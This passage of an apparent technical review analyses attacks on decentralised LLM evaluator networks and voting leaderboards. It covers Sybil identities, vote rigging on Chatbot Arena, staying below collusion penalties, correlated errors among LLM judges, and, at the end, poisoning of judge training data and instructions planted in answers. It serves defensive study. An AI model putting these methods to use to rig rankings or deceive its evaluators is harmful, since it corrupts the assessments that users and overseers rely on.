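A separate test without attackers varied the number of evaluators per answer. The answering nodes' average reward stayed near 0.54, but the evaluators' average reward fell from 0.94 with one evaluator to 0.84 with two, 0.82 with three and 0.81 with five. A lone evaluator gets the maximum score for agreement whatever it reports, because its own score is the consensus.

### Why inflated scores gain trust

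After each round, the network updates the weight of every participating evaluator:

new weight = old weight × (1 + λ × (0.5 − |score − consensus| / 10)).

The constant λ sets how fast an evaluator's weight changes, and the weight has to stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. An evaluator gains weight whenever its score is within 5 points, or half the scale, of the consensus.

Suppose two honest evaluators give an answer 6 points, while a third adds 3 points to every score and gives it 9. The consensus is 7, so the third evaluator is only 2 points away from it. With λ = 0.1, the third evaluator's weight doubles in about 24 rounds, and the honest evaluators' weights double in about 18. All three weights eventually reach the maximum, and the weighted mean then equals the plain mean. Because the inflated score also raises the consensus, the third evaluator would have to add more than 7.5 points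 to lose weight.

The scores of the evaluator that ran against the truth were on average 2.1 points from the consensus, so it also tended to gain trust. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that many weights may drift up to the maximum, and they recommend a better-calibrated rule.

A stricter threshold of 1.5 points would have separated the bad evaluator from the other four in this case, since they were on average only 0.9 to 1.0 points from the consensus. But an attacker who knows the threshold can stay within it. For example, on a panel of three with equal weights, an evaluator who adds 2 points is only 1.3 points from the mean.

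### Reputation in Fortytwo

Larin and colleagues give each node in Fortytwo a reputation with two parts:

reputation = w × ranking score + (1 − w) × answer score.

The constant w sets the balance between judging well and answering well. Both scores are running averages. After each round, the network updates the ranking score:

new ranking score = β × old ranking score + (1 − β) × share of the node's comparisons that match the consensus.

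The answer score uses the same formula but replaces that share with 1 if the node's answer won the round and 0 if it didn't. When the network fits the Bradley-Terry model, it weights each comparison by the reputation of the node that made it. One comparison by a node with a reputation of 0.9 counts as much as three by nodes with 0.3.

In a test on 198 graduate-level science questions, ranking without these weights lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%, or by about three questions. The weights therefore seem to help only slightly when nodes are honest but differ in skill.

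Larin and colleagues also added nodes that ranked answers randomly or adversarially. They say that reputation lets the network tolerate more than a third of such nodes, but they report usable accuracy, above 70%, with up to 30% bad nodes. That is still a reasonable result, since plain majority voting with the same models reached 68.7% on these questions. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if hostile nodes earned a good reputation first.

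Both designs come from companies that build such networks, DGrid AI (Tian and colleagues) and Fortytwo (Larin and colleagues). Tian and colleagues report that their trust weights had little effect, which makes their results more credible. Independent tests of either network would still be valuable.

### Influence earned by agreement

In both designs, evaluators gain influence by agreeing with a consensus that their influence helps determine. This works well when the consensus is usually right, but accurate evaluators lose influence when it is wrong. In the network simulated by Tian and colleagues, an evaluator who correctly scores an answer 9 when the consensus is 5 gets only 60% of the maximum reward for agreement, before costs.

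Suppose ten nodes under Fortytwo's formula each start with a ranking score of 0.5, and six of them make the same mistake about a certain type of question. The four accurate nodes start with 40% of the total influence. If the two groups disagree on every comparison and β is 0.9, the accurate nodes' share falls to about 12% after ten rounds, counting only the ranking score. If they disagree on only a fifth of comparisons, the share falls more slowly and settles at about 35%. The numbers are the same if the six nodes are hostile rather than mistaken.

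Agreement can also be a poor sign of quality. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agreement among evaluators as one of several signals of a good answer. Agreement's correlation with reference quality was −0.38 across 2,000 answers, though its rank correlation was close to zero. The relationship was negative for question answering and weakly positive for summaries. They warn that agreement is especially misleading when some evaluators tend to give better answers lower scores.

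A patient attacker can use reputation to turn a minority of nodes into a majority of the influence. Suppose four nodes out of ten are hostile but behave well for months, matching the consensus in 95% of comparisons. The six honest nodes run a variety of models and match it in only 60%. If reputation depends only on these comparisons, the four hostile nodes have 51% of the influence. If they then all submit the same false ranking, it can become the consensus, and the honest nodes lose reputation for contradicting it.

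An attacker can lose little ranking score even when the attack fails. In a 35-node network where every node submits an answer, each node makes up to 105 random comparisons, and each answer appears in about six of them. A hostile node that reverses those six for one answer and judges the rest honestly lowers its agreement for that round by about 6 percentage points. With β = 0.9, its ranking score falls by only 0.006, apart from any penalties for collusion.

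### Questions with known answers

An operator can break this circle by mixing in calibration questions with known answers. An evaluator's weight then depends on being right, and an accurate dissenter can show that the majority is wrong. Tian and colleagues suggest adding such questions occasionally. Larin and colleagues use them at entry and also compare nodes' rankings with known results. If a node's reputation falls below a threshold, the network resets it to zero and the node must retake the full test. This lets an accurate dissenter return, but it may lose its influence again if its reputation then depends mainly on consensus.

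Calibration questions work only if evaluators can't recognise them. Operators can't reuse the same questions for long, because evaluators may share the answers. Fortytwo therefore changes the numbers and wording of its test questions. It also turns some user requests into tests. If the network itself supplies the correct answers to those, evaluators are again being judged against their own consensus.

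The main drawback of calibration questions is how many are needed. To distinguish an evaluator who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, an operator needs about 50 questions. Distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 200. If one task in twenty is a calibration question, an evaluator has to complete about 1,000 tasks in the first case and 4,000 in the second before the operator can tell. About 5% of the evaluators' effort also goes to testing and produces no new evaluations.

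These tests are good at detecting careless evaluators and those who lie often, but like any random check, they tend to miss lies about a single company. If that company's answers make up 1% of all tasks, 50 random calibration questions have only a 39% chance of including even one, and a single wrong verdict looks like an ordinary mistake. An operator who suspects such an attack has to include many calibration questions that use answers from the companies that would benefit.

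The method also requires a correct answer that the operator can verify. For essays and summaries, the operator has to rely on experts or a rough substitute. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained evaluators that don't need a reference answer when they score. The best evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with measured quality on questions but only 0.20 on summaries. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the quality measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. An operator who calibrated with that measure could reduce the weight of evaluators who recognise a good summary that is worded differently from the reference.

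## Can an attacker win with many identities or planned votes?

A network can take influence away from an evaluator with a bad record, but this achieves little if the evaluator can return under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many evaluators at once.

Suppose 100 honest evaluators and ten hostile ones score an answer. With one identity each, the hostile evaluators make up 9% of the panel and barely move its median. With ten identities each, they make up half of the panel, and the median no longer protects the result. Every limit on the bad fraction α therefore assumes a limit on identities. *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems* (Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov) argues that systems without a central authority are always open to this attack.

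### One participant, many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes the participants in a network from the identities they present. Members of an open network see only each other's messages, so they can't tell how many computers sent them. The only direct proof that two identities belong to different participants is completing a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time limit. The table shows how many identities an attacker can create under different admission rules.

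| How the network admits identities | What an attacker can create |
|---|---|
| All identities prove their computing power at the same time | Ten identities with ten times the minimum equipment |
| Identities prove their computing power one after another | Any number |
| A newcomer needs q existing identities to vouch for it | Any number, once the attackers hold q identities |
| As above, but members test newcomers at different times | One identity for every q honest members, even with the minimum equipment |

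Testing identities one at a time fails because a computer that has solved one puzzle can then solve the next. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the network can require each identity to keep a large file and repeatedly check that it still has it. But these tests only work if the file fills most of the participant's storage.

If each bad participant can hold g identities, a network that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ/g of bad participants. If φ is one half and g is ten, the network tolerates 5% bad participants. This estimate is conservative. The attack in the opening example needed 9%, because the fake identities also enlarged the panel.

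Douceur concludes that a large open network can't prevent the attack without an authority that vouches for identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, he offers no way for that authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a website that limits votes per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a change in their rules can weaken the limit.

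### Trust that an attacker can copy

Reputation is a limited defense because fake identities can earn it too. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation system can prevent attackers from gaining by creating fake identities. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if renaming the participants wouldn't change their scores. An attacker can create one fake identity for each real participant and have the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do. The fake version of the most trusted participant then gets the same score as the real one, because the system can't distinguish the copy from the original.

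An asymmetric system measures trust from the viewpoint of a chosen participant. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such systems resist the attack. Some systems that meet them let trust flow from the chosen participant to others through links of limited capacity. In these systems, if the links from honest participants to the attacker's group can carry five votes in total, the group gets at most five votes, whether it has ten identities or 10,000.

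A public leaderboard has no natural viewpoint, so its operator would have to name the evaluators from whom trust starts. Like other uses of trusted judgments, this depends just as much on choosing them well. Fortytwo's reputation formula treats all nodes alike, and the only thing an attacker can't copy is the ability to answer Fortytwo's calibration questions.

Later researchers have looked for weaker conditions. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) showed that an impossibility result from 2011 does not hold under a more rigorous definition of when an attack benefits the attacker. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, study the trade-off among covering many kinds of contribution, doing without a trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks.

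### Recognising anonymous models

On Chatbot Arena, an attacker first has to find out which models wrote the anonymous answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined how well this anonymity protects the ranking. They worked with the site's operators and simulated the attack on about 1.7 million past votes.

Asking a model for its name doesn't help an attacker much, because the platform discards votes when an answer reveals the name. But models differ in their choice of words. Given suitable questions, a simple classifier that only counted words identified most of the 22 models tested with about 95% accuracy.

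The simulated attacker requests one contest after another. If the classifier detects the target model, the attacker votes for or against it. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the contest without voting.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Contests requested |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

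Within the top five, moving a model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight possible cases. The model in third place was harder to push down, probably because it already had 77,509 votes. Models near the bottom had far fewer votes and were easier to move.

The vote counts in the table are probably too low because they appear to omit votes the attacker would cast by mistake. With 129 models, the target should appear in about 698 of 45,000 contests, which nearly matches the table's 696 votes. But the simulation assumes that the classifier also mistakes 5% of other models' answers for the target's, which would add more than 4,000 votes. These would mostly be spread across other models, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

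### What the attack costs

Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as

(N/m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the classifier,

where N is the number of actions and m is the number that the platform allows per account. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440 for the classifier. The platform has always had some defences, so the actual cost was higher.

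Suppose an account costs $1 and can request 100 contests. Moving from second place to first would take 450 accounts, or $450, which wouldn't deter a company. If the limit were 100 contests per day, 45 accounts could do it in ten days. Such limits slow an attack and make it more visible, but they make it expensive only if accounts are hard to get.

The platform could also ignore votes on questions that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to train a classifier for every new question, at an estimated $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 contests. But if the platform checks only questions that received votes, the attacker needs about 5,000 new ones, including those with mistaken votes, and pays about $11,000. A company promoting its own model might pay almost nothing, because it could recognise the model's answers from its own records.

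The platform already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. When the paper appeared in January 2025, the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which tries to distinguish people from bots. At that time, they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because careful attackers are hard to detect. Huang and colleagues tested a method that compares a person's votes with what the current ranking predicts, and flags patterns that fewer than 1% of honest voters would produce. When simulated attackers voted on models they didn't care about, the method caught those who voted at random but missed those who followed the public ranking.

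The platform could also catch these attackers by publishing slightly altered scores. Attackers who relied on those scores would repeat the alterations in their votes, while honest voters wouldn't. Larger alterations caught more attackers but changed the published order of the models more. That is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, since people visit it to see the order.

### Votes on other models

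The attacker in these simulations wastes most contests because the target appears in so few of them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can also use contests without the target. This attacker identifies both models in every contest and casts whichever vote most helps the target.

This works because of how the platform fits the Bradley-Terry model. At the fitted strengths, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For a target T, this means that

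wins of T = Σ n(T, j) × s(T) / (s(T) + s(j)),

where n(T, j) is the number of contests between T and model j. Suppose T has won 60 of 100 contests, all of them against model A. If A has a strength of 1, T has a strength of 1.5. The attacker now votes for A against other models until A's strength doubles to 2. If T stayed at 1.5, the model would expect it to win only 43 of the 100 contests, but T still has 60 wins. The fit therefore raises T's strength to 3, and T may overtake models it has never met.

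The attacker can also vote against the model just ahead of the target. On a real leaderboard, each model has faced many opponents, so a single vote has a much smaller effect. Min and colleagues prove only informally that the target's score changes, and they use simulations to measure the change. The table shows how many places a model ranked 92nd out of 129 gained when the attacker knew the names of all the competing models.

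| New contests | Voting only on the target | Voting on every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

According to the paper's abstract, "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible for a gain of one place in the crowded middle of the table, but the smallest number of votes in these results is 5,000. The figures are also easy to misread next to those from Huang and colleagues, who count only votes on the target. The target appears about 310 times in 20,000 contests, so an attacker who votes only on the target casts about 310 votes and gains five places, while one who votes in every contest casts 20,000 and gains ten. The new attack gains more places from the same number of contests but far fewer per vote, so which attack is more practical depends on what the platform limits.

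The attack raised the target by five or six places even when the target never appeared in a new contest, so a platform can't protect a model just by showing it less often.

Recognising every model is harder than recognising one. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the classifier identified the right model about 79% of the time. An attacker with access to the past votes raised four target models by two to nine places. With only the published scores, the attacker raised them by one to four places, hardly more than by voting only on the target with perfect recognition. But in the larger simulation, the published scores were almost as useful as the full records, so keeping the votes secret may not help much.

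Growth has made the leaderboard only somewhat harder to manipulate. In August 2026 it had 7.9 million votes, or about 40,000 per model, compared with 26,000 in the simulations. If the gaps between neighbouring models were the same, an attacker would need about 50% more votes than in the simulations.

Counting only a random sample of the votes wouldn't help either. Ma and colleagues show that such a sample contains the same mixture of honest and false votes as the full set. The attacker in their model plans each false vote from the results so far, but can't change past votes or foresee future ones.

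### Filtering planned votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences. One of them, suspending people who make the same choice many times in a row, removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. An attacker can avoid suspension by varying those choices.

The second defence was the statistical test for unusual voters. It detected attackers who planned their votes from the full records. When these attackers mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Attackers who planned from the published scores were hard to detect even when they didn't mix in ordinary votes.

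The third defence filters votes instead of voters, so it also works against an attacker with many accounts. It discards a vote for the weaker model if the existing ranking gives the stronger one a high chance of winning. With the limit set at a 70% chance, the attacker still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter also distorts honest results. If a model wins 75% of honest votes against a rival, the filter discards the other 25%, and the model seems to win every new contest. An underrated model would struggle to rise, because the filter would discard many of the votes that could correct its ranking.

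### Making identities expensive

Requiring logins makes identities harder to obtain because each is tied to an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Most honest visitors already have one of these, while an attacker has to obtain hundreds. The platform relies on the phone company or email provider to verify identities, so the protection is only as good as that company's checks. Huang and colleagues warn that people may vote differently when they are no longer anonymous. They concede that no such barrier would stop a wealthy attacker who hires many real people.

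Fees and puzzles at registration have a similar effect, but honest newcomers face them too. They must deter an attacker who wants hundreds of accounts without deterring a newcomer who wants one.

If influence is proportional to the amount deposited, or staked, an attacker gains nothing by splitting a deposit among 100 identities. The bad fraction is then a share of the money deposited instead of a share of the identities. If honest evaluators have deposited $1 million, an attacker can match their influence by depositing another $1 million, and may get it back unless the network detects the attack and confiscates the deposit. Larin and colleagues reject stake-based influence because it gives the wealthiest participants the most influence.

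### Fortytwo's entry tests

Fortytwo requires proof of ability instead. A newcomer chooses subjects, such as mathematics or programming, and answers test questions in them. Each correct answer earns points according to the computing work it takes, and the newcomer needs a minimum total to enter.

A capable model can pass these tests under one name after another. Douceur showed that tests taken at different times require resources for each identity but don't limit how many identities an attacker can create. Fortytwo's regular rounds come closer to a simultaneous test, since all nodes answer at once. But they all answer the same question, so an attacker can work out one answer and reword it for each identity. The attacker can also rank the other nodes' answers once and reuse that ranking for every identity's comparisons.

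Fortytwo sends each question only to nodes that specialise in its subject. If 35 honest nodes cover a subject, 36 fake identities that pass its tests form a majority, even if the whole network has 10,000 nodes. The network also lowers its entry requirements for subjects in which it lacks specialists, and an attacker can take over these subjects most easily.

### A penalty for mutual support

To detect collusion, Fortytwo records how often node i ranks node j's answer in the top half. With N nodes of equal quality, this should happen in a share N/(2(N − 1)) of rounds, or 51.5% for 35 nodes. The penalty starts at 1.2 times that share, or about 62%. Above this threshold, the network multiplies the node's weight by

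exp(−λ × (share of rounds − threshold)),

where λ is typically between 10 and 20.

| Rounds in which i ranks j in the top half | Weight left with λ = 10 | Weight left with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 44% | 19% |
| 80% | 16% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.05% |

Nodes that always support each other receive a severe penalty, but colluders who stay just below the threshold avoid it. They can support each other in the 61% of rounds that matter most to them and rank each other low in the rest.

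A larger group can support one of its members in every round. Suppose five colluders take turns, with all five promoting the same member's answer in a given round and ranking the others honestly. Each member is promoted in 20% of rounds and, if their answers are of average quality, reaches the top half in 51.5% of the rest. Together with the promoted rounds, that makes 61% of all rounds, which is again below the threshold.

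The penalty can hit nodes that are better than the rest. If a node's answers belong in the top half in 80% of rounds, honest nodes will rank them there, and the node will lose 84% to 97% of its weight. The formula assumes that every node is equally likely to do well in each round, but Fortytwo's reputation system exists because some nodes are better than others.

Comparing node i's support for j with the other nodes' support for j would be fairer. A strong node would have 80% support from every other node, so no single supporter would stand out. The five colluders would still differ from honest nodes by only about 10 percentage points. With 35 nodes to compare, the network would need several hundred rounds to distinguish that difference from chance.

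### Does a Sybil attack pay?

Larin and colleagues claim that a Sybil attack in Fortytwo can't be profitable with more than one identity if λ is above 10 and entry costs far exceed running costs. They base this on simulations but don't describe how they ran them.

The paper's formula for the attacker's income also leaves out the 62% threshold. Under this formula with λ = 10, two identities that rank each other in the top half in 51.5% of rounds, as any two average honest nodes would, keep only 0.6% of their income. Under the penalty as the paper defines it, they would keep all of it. If the simulations used the income formula, almost any second identity would appear unprofitable, whether or not it colluded.

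High entry costs don't rule out an attack with many identities either. A fake identity that behaves honestly has the same costs and income as an honest node, so if running one node is profitable, running 20 probably is too. An attacker can build up a group this way and use it to attack later.

Fortytwo also discounts rounds in which many nodes arrive suddenly. If a round has twice the average number of nodes, it counts only a quarter to a half as much towards reputation. An attacker who adds identities slowly avoids most of this discount, because the average rises with them. The network also ties each reputation to a cryptographic key to prevent its sale, but an owner could sell the key itself.

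Finally, the calculation counts only what the network pays its nodes. If users ask the network which software to buy, a vendor could lose money on every fake identity and still profit from the sales.

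## What if the honest evaluators share a weakness?

A network that kept out every fake identity and hostile evaluator would still produce wrong rankings if its honest evaluators all made the same mistakes. The classic argument for trusting an honest panel is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns votes between a right and a wrong answer. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is right more often as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

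Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With nine judges, the figure rises to 90.1%.

The calculation assumes the judges are independent when it multiplies their probabilities. If the three judges are copies of one model, they always vote alike, and their majority is right only 70% of the time.

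Real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where something misleads most of them. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. Nine such judges voting together are right about 75% of the time, and no larger panel can exceed 75%, because extra votes on the difficult quarter make the wrong answer more likely to win.

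### The effective number of judges

A short calculation shows how much information a correlated panel carries. Suppose N judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of φσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)φ) / N.

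The mean of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)φ).

N_eff falls from N when φ is 0 to 1 when φ is 1. As the panel grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. For example, if nine judges have typical errors of 0.9 points, a correlation of 0.4 raises the error of their mean from 0.3 points to 0.61, and using 900 judges would reduce it only to 0.57.

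The formula also applies to right-or-wrong verdicts if a wrong verdict counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0. It is then exact for the share of judges who are wrong, but only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli measured this correlation for nine models from seven families: those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

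N_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With that correlation, no panel could exceed about 2.6 effective judges, and five judges already provide 1.96.

The table shows this test (MNLI) and three others. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences. The task is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses in AlphaNLI and the better of two answers in RewardBench.

| Test | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected from independent judges |
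|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from simulations in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently. The 94% for the main test is plausible. If each judge is right 68% of the time and is equally likely to pick either wrong label, nine independent votes give the right label in about 95% of cases, partly because the wrong votes often split.

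Unanimous verdicts, which covered 319 items, were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Some items are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. To test this explanation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. But a pair of sentences that people find easy may still confuse every model, and this test counts such cases as dependence between the judges.

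The human labels are contested, since at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On the rest, a model may choose a reasonable reading that many people shared, and the test would still count it as an error. If all nine models choose the same minority reading, the test counts a shared error where there may be a legitimate difference of opinion.

But contested labels can't explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer items, the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective judges, and on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, they provided 1.99. The size of the accuracy gap is less certain, since it is 22 points on the main test but 6.8 points on RewardBench, where there is less room for improvement.

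Kohli also estimates that panels of ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective judges. The estimate draws labels at random from the pool of annotators, so it doesn't account for particular people tending to make the same mistakes. Real human panels may therefore be less independent than it suggests.

### Different companies, similar errors

Using models from different companies helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

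Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels or adding randomness to the answers didn't help either, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

All nine models are older than the strongest ones available in October 2026, and Kohli describes the figures as a snapshot. Results for other panels differ somewhat. Li and colleagues found about two effective judges among 32, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 effective judges for its main panel of ten open-weight models, which implies an average correlation of about 0.21. It also found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

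Ignoring the correlation can make chance results look like discoveries. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* drew many samples of 100 answer pairs and tested each sample in two ways. 79% of the samples gave a statistically significant result when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted only once. An operator who wants more certainty therefore needs to have more answers judged, because extra votes on the same answers add little.

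### Why reweighting recovered so little

The best stable result in Kohli's tests came from the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability without known answers. On AlphaNLI, it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. On the main test, its accuracy was 70.7%, lower than that of a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy reached 72.2% on that test and closed less than 1% of the gap. A method that also uses the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

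Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The nine judges' accuracies on the main test ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights proportional to accuracy, any five judges outweigh the other four, so weighting can do little except settle ties, and only 11 of the 1,000 items were tied.

Giving all the weight to the best judge, which is also a weighting scheme, would have closed between a third and almost half of the gap on the other three tests. An operator needs known answers to identify that judge, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. But with enough known answers, more selective weighting could evidently close a good deal of the gap. It couldn't help with the 51 items in the main test that all nine judges got wrong.

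### Several votes from one model

Asking one model several times is simpler than running several models, but the votes are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to judge the same pair of answers up to five times, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary. On a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes therefore carried as much information as about one independent vote from a Qwen3 model, or 1.3 to 1.4 from a MiniMax model.

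The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Yang and colleagues cite this as a sign that extra votes barely help, but it is a poor test of the jury theorem, under which extra votes improve accuracy only if each judge is right more than half the time. With five independent votes at 46.3% accuracy, the majority would have been right about 43% of the time.

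Their predictions are better evidence. Predictions of a panel's accuracy on this benchmark were typically off by 7.8 points when the judges were assumed to be independent, but by only 0.8 points when the measured correlation between them was included. Panels that mixed models from different families were also less accurate than independent judges would have been.

### Judges who approve too much

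When judges share a bias in a known direction, changing the voting rule can help more than adding judges. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a National University of Singapore study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

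A majority vote can't correct this weakness, because most judges approve most of the invalid feedback. Suppose 14 independent judges each flag 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. Rejecting feedback only when a majority of at least eight flag it would catch 1% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting it after four flags would catch 48% and wrongly reject 0.2% of valid feedback.

AICET found that this four-vote veto cut the largest error in estimating a model's quality to 2.8%, from 14.8% under majority voting. The veto also handled missing or malformed verdicts better, about 9.7% of the total. However, wrongly approved and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out in such an estimate, so a small error doesn't mean the panel judged each answer correctly.

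The veto also gives a hostile minority more power to block answers. Four hostile judges out of 14 can reject any answer they choose, while a strict majority rule would require eight. The operator has to know which way the judges are biased, because a veto makes the problem worse if they already reject too many good answers.

With some human labels, an operator can correct the bias directly. Suppose judges approve 96% of valid answers and 75% of invalid ones, and they approve 93% of a new model's answers. If v is the true share of valid answers, then

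0.96v + 0.75(1 − v) = 0.93,

which gives v = 86%. AICET used a more elaborate version of this correction that models each judge's bias. Its largest error was 1.2% after calibration on five sets of human labels, which took about 200 hours of work. The correction assumes that judges treat the new model's answers as they treated the earlier ones, so it can fail if the new model has learned to exploit their weakness.

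### A guarantee that needs more than four judges

Acharya and colleagues extend their guarantee for the geometric median to correlated judges. In the extended version, the limit on the error stays the same but holds with a probability of at least

1 − 1/(β² × N_eff).

The safety margin β must be smaller than 1/2 − α. If no judges are bad, β² is therefore less than 1/4, and the formula gives a positive probability only with more than four effective judges. If 20% of the judges are bad, more than 11 effective judges are needed.

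The researchers found the correlation for this formula by recording whether each judge's scores were close to the reference scores and comparing the results between judges. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, so a panel of three has about 1.5 effective judges. Even an unlimited number of judges would have at most 2.2. The formula then gives minus 80% at best, so it guarantees nothing for these judges, whatever the size of the panel.

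Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is uninformative for their panels of three, but their example of a panel for which it would be useful is wrong. They consider 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and a margin of β = 0.2, and give the effective number of judges as 3.6 to 7. Their own formula gives only 4.4 for 30 such judges, and never more than 5 however many are added. A margin of 0.2 requires an effective number above 25.

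The paper also uses correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' scores to explain why three judges are enough. These correlations are between the scores, not the judges' errors. Two judges who never made mistakes would always give the same scores and have a correlation of 1, so the formula would count them as one judge. The experiments are better evidence for using three judges, because adding a fourth improved accuracy very little.

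The geometric median may still be accurate when judges are strongly correlated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to be on any particular answer. An attacker may look for the cases where it fails.

### Attacks on many honest judges at once

Shared errors matter more under attack than in ordinary use, because an attacker can try many answers and submit the one that works. Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 5% of bad answers. If they err independently, a majority approves 0.12% of bad answers, and an attacker who tries 100 of them has an 11% chance of getting one approved. But if 1% of bad answers fool all five judges, the chance rises to at least 63%.

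*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how this selection affects judges that decide whether a model's answer is harmful. Researchers use such judges to measure how often attacks on a model succeed. One common attack generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one that looks most harmful to a judge. That answer may be harmful, or the judge may have misread a harmless one.

The researchers collected answers that one judge had marked as harmful, then had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. Four other judges then rated the answers, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

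The sample contains only answers that the first judge considered harmful, so that result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. This selection makes the result more worrying for a panel, because if the other judges' errors were unrelated to the first judge's, they should have recognised most of its mistakes. Their poor accuracy suggests that answers that mislead one judge often mislead others, although the unusual writing produced by the attacks may also have confused them.

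The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues divides attacks on model judges into those that corrupt a judge during its preparation and those that act through the material it later reads.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Reported effect | How it can affect a whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A small share of the examples used to train a judge | Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score | The judges share training data |
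| Grading instructions | The wording of the criteria | Accuracy fell by up to 27.9% in judging harmlessness | The judges share instructions |
| Planted instructions | Text inside the answer | Average success of 89% to 99% for the strongest method on four open models | The judges obey similar instructions |
| Surface features | Symbols or short phrases | Up to 80–90% of empty answers passed as correct | The judges rely on similar cues |

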